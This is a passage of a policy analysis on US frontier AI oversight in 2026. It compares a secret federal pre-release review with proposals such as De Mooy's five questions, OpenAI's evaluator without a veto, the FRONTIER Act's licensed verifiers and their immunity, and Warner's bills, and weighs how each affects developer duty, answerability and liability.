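The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Even if no company had any influence, a test could be poor because nobody else had looked at it.

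Company influence could still grow over time. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, Khan (2026) warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". For frontier models, that party is usually a developer. Khan thinks public notice and comment keep this influence from becoming capture, and the federal framework has neither.

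Even if the industry captured the test, the developer would be no less responsible in law. A court could still find the whole industry's practice inadequate, as one did in the case of the tugs that had no radios. Capture would matter more if Congress later gave the test legal force.

### The case that responsibility stays with developers

A defender of the closed review could reply that a voluntary process that grants no approval does not reduce a developer's responsibility. The company still decides whether to release the model, and officials have not promised anyone that it is safe. The company has no certificate to show a court, and there is no federal requirement that could override a claim under state law.

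Publishing the standard might itself weaken developers' responsibility. A developer that knows its model must complete fewer than 20 of 40 tasks to pass may stop improving its safeguards when the model completes 19, whereas one that doesn't know the threshold has a reason to keep improving them. The *Titanic*'s owners met a public standard for lifeboats that was far too low. Companies can also ask legislators to protect anyone who complies with a published standard, which is harder to do when the standard is unpublished.

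This is a good argument about liability, and the federal framework leaves developers almost fully exposed to lawsuits. It is less convincing about the danger of a ceiling, because the companies that attended the briefings know at least some of what the framework contains. They can treat it as a ceiling too, and the public can't see how low it is. Congress can also publish a standard without making compliance a defence. OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

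The effect on developers therefore depends on two separate choices: whether outsiders can read the standard, and what legal effect the review has.

| Effect of the review | Secret standard | Public standard |
|---|---|---|
| Officials only give advice | The developer keeps the duty and the liability, but explains itself only to officials | The developer keeps both, and outsiders can question it |
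| Officials approve each release | Officials share the duty, and the public can't tell who failed | Officials share the duty, and the public can see what each side did |
| Approval blocks lawsuits | An injured person gets no explanation and no payment | An injured person may get an explanation but no payment |

When a standard is closed and officials only advise, the developer keeps its duty but is no longer answerable for it. The June order describes the federal review as advisory. The developer explains its model to people who have promised to keep its secrets. If they are satisfied, they have no need to tell anyone, and if they aren't, the order gives them no power to act. The GPT-5.6 launch looked more like approval under a secret standard, which also starts to make the developer's duty less clear.

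The original conclusion is therefore too broad. A closed process makes a developer less answerable to the public and makes negligence harder to prove, because the evidence is harder to get, but it doesn't remove the developer's legal duty or liability. A public standard with strong preemption would do more to remove them than the secret framework does.

### Proposals to open up the existing review

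De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
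- What will the government tell the public, and when?

As remedies, De Mooy also suggests letting developers release a model if officials do not finish reviewing it in time, and letting them appeal to another government authority against a restriction. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

These changes would make officials much more answerable, but would do less to make developers explain themselves. One could also backfire. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five outcomes, including "proceed", with a written reason. A developer could show a "proceed" finding to a jury, and it would look much more like approval than anything the June order provides. Officials could reduce this risk by stating in each finding that it is not evidence of safety. None of the five questions covers who should take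 part in writing the standard, although De Mooy warns about a permanent system that developers, researchers and the public had no part in shaping.

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the review classified and voluntary, but would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and don't rely on developers for money. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

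A few experts at such a centre would probably notice if the answers to 12 of the 40 intrusion tasks were online. But the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose tests they were checking.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to go through CAISI's tests before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. The centre could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would remain responsible for the decision to release it, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

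This arrangement keeps the advantage of a voluntary review, because the developer can't claim that the government approved its model. It adds the public explanation that the federal framework lacks. If the centre advised more testing and the developer went ahead anyway, the patient's lawyers could quote the advice.

The proposal suits OpenAI in other ways. A developer could release its model without penalty if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weak unless Congress gave the centre far more money than it has now. Khan adds that the proposal states liability as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable rule. Anthropic's plan, which Khan describes as modelled on the FAA, would instead let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests. That would do more to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would also give developers an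 approval they could cite.

### The House bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It ranges from frontier safety to job training and cybersecurity, and would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law. One section would require large developers to hire private "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI's director. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these organizations would audit the developers twice a year and send reports to the director.

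On 23 July the sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill based on the draft. They shortened the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. They also added help with cyber weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk and left out a section protecting whistleblowers. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The revision took about seven weeks, slightly less time than the agencies had for the secret framework.

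Trahan has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, and the bill would give the work to a new under secretary of commerce. It has three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each release and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
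- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verifier.

The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the safety plans, so developers would no longer have full discretion in writing them. Every regulation under the bill would have to go through notice and comment. Breaking the main rules could cost up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, and both the federal government and state attorneys general could sue. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

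The bill doesn't require approval for each release, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the secretary could renew it. The secretary would have to publish final orders with reasons, and the developer could get a hearing and go to court.

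These limits meet several of the Center for American Progress's demands. They would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But they might not have prevented the June export controls, because the commerce secretary justified those controls by citing the risk of foreign military use.

Two details weaken the bill. First, the under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if more efficient methods made smaller models dangerous. Second, a private verifier would propose its own benchmarks when it applied for a licence. The public could comment on the rules for licences, but the 40 intrusion tasks would probably be in the application, which the bill doesn't require the government to publish or open to comment.

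### State laws under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets.

State laws that apply to everyone would survive, which should include ordinary negligence law. A developer might still cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict holding it liable for too little outside testing is a state requirement about audits. The exception for general laws is a good answer to that argument, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by adding a sentence that preserves injury claims.

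The timing is a more serious problem. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans, and the licensed verifiers would start later still. California could lose the power to enforce its planning rules up to a year before the federal ones replaced them. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal, which would also override state laws on frontier safety. A court might decide that the ban on "new" obligations doesn't cover existing laws, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

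The June draft's effect on state law is less clear. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year override, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the California, New York and Illinois laws.

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. They also want binding standards set by the government, not the companies, and compulsory independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would meet much of the request on audits, but its limits on state law conflict directly with the letter.

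### Private verifiers with legal protection

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would report on a developer at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier, which would then give an opinion on whether it was adequate. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

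The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is a decision about how much danger the public should accept, and the bill would give much of it to a private company that the developer had hired.

The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury that a verifier caused through wilful misconduct, so a business that lost only money could not sue. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules and the government's guidelines could not be found to have committed it.

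There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a small auditing company could never pay for a disaster that killed hundreds of people and might not find an insurer. Without protection, few companies would apply for a licence. But a verifier with this much immunity loses one of its main financial reasons to be careful, and still has a reason to please the developer that pays it.

The bill relies mostly on the verifier's licence to correct this. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditor would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will still begin too late without records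 made at the time and truly independent verification.

The verifiers' immunity doesn't extend to developers, so victims could still sue the company that built the model. This matters more for responsibility than anything else about the verifiers. However, the developer would show the jury its clean reports, and if the jury believed them, the victims might recover nothing from anyone. An early version of California's SB 813 in 2025 would have moved liability away from certified developers by helping them defend themselves against injury claims. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this.

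The verifier's immunity probably wouldn't apply to the stroke patient's case in the earlier example, since one injury falls far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe. For the same reason, the verifier might never have looked for that kind of harm.

### Warner's bills

Democratic Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA access at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model was available. The bill would also create an AI risk board at NIST and a public registry.

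The government could not block a release or order changes, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. The NSA would only offer voluntary guidance. The developer would remain fully responsible but explain itself mostly to an intelligence agency. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes the bill's system for reporting safety incidents as voluntary, so the public might learn little about these incidents.

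A second Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, reached the Senate floor on 29 September, the day of the Accord. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The table compares the main proposals.

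| Proposal | Duty | Answerability | Liability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the five questions | Stays with the developer, though a "proceed" finding could blur it | Officials explain much more | No direct change | Better information, but no role in drafting |
| Research centres as assessors | No change | More experts question the tests, in private | No direct change | A few outside experts |
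| Compulsory evaluation without a veto | Stays with the developer | The developer publishes the findings and its response | No blanket safe harbour, but few details | Depends on how CAISI writes its methods |
| Great American AI Act draft | Large developers must hire verifiers | Verifiers report to CAISI | Depends partly on how far it overrides state law | The sponsors published a draft and revised it |
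| FRONTIER Act | Developers must follow published plans | Audits, incident reports and redacted assessments | Developers get no immunity, but verifiers get a lot | Comment periods on regulations, but not on verifiers' tests |
| Secure AI Development Act | Stays with the developer, which must give the NSA access | Mostly to the NSA | Daily fines for refusing access | Depends on who sits on the risk board |

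### After the November elections

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and no vote on it seems to have followed. The broader House text is still a draft. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

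Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January. One likely starting point for new legislation is a set of principles from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell wants mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

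Before the election, Senate negotiators were already drafting a stronger bill than those in the House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. A new law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. The White House has already asked for a single national standard, so it may insist on limiting state laws even if it resists the duty of care.
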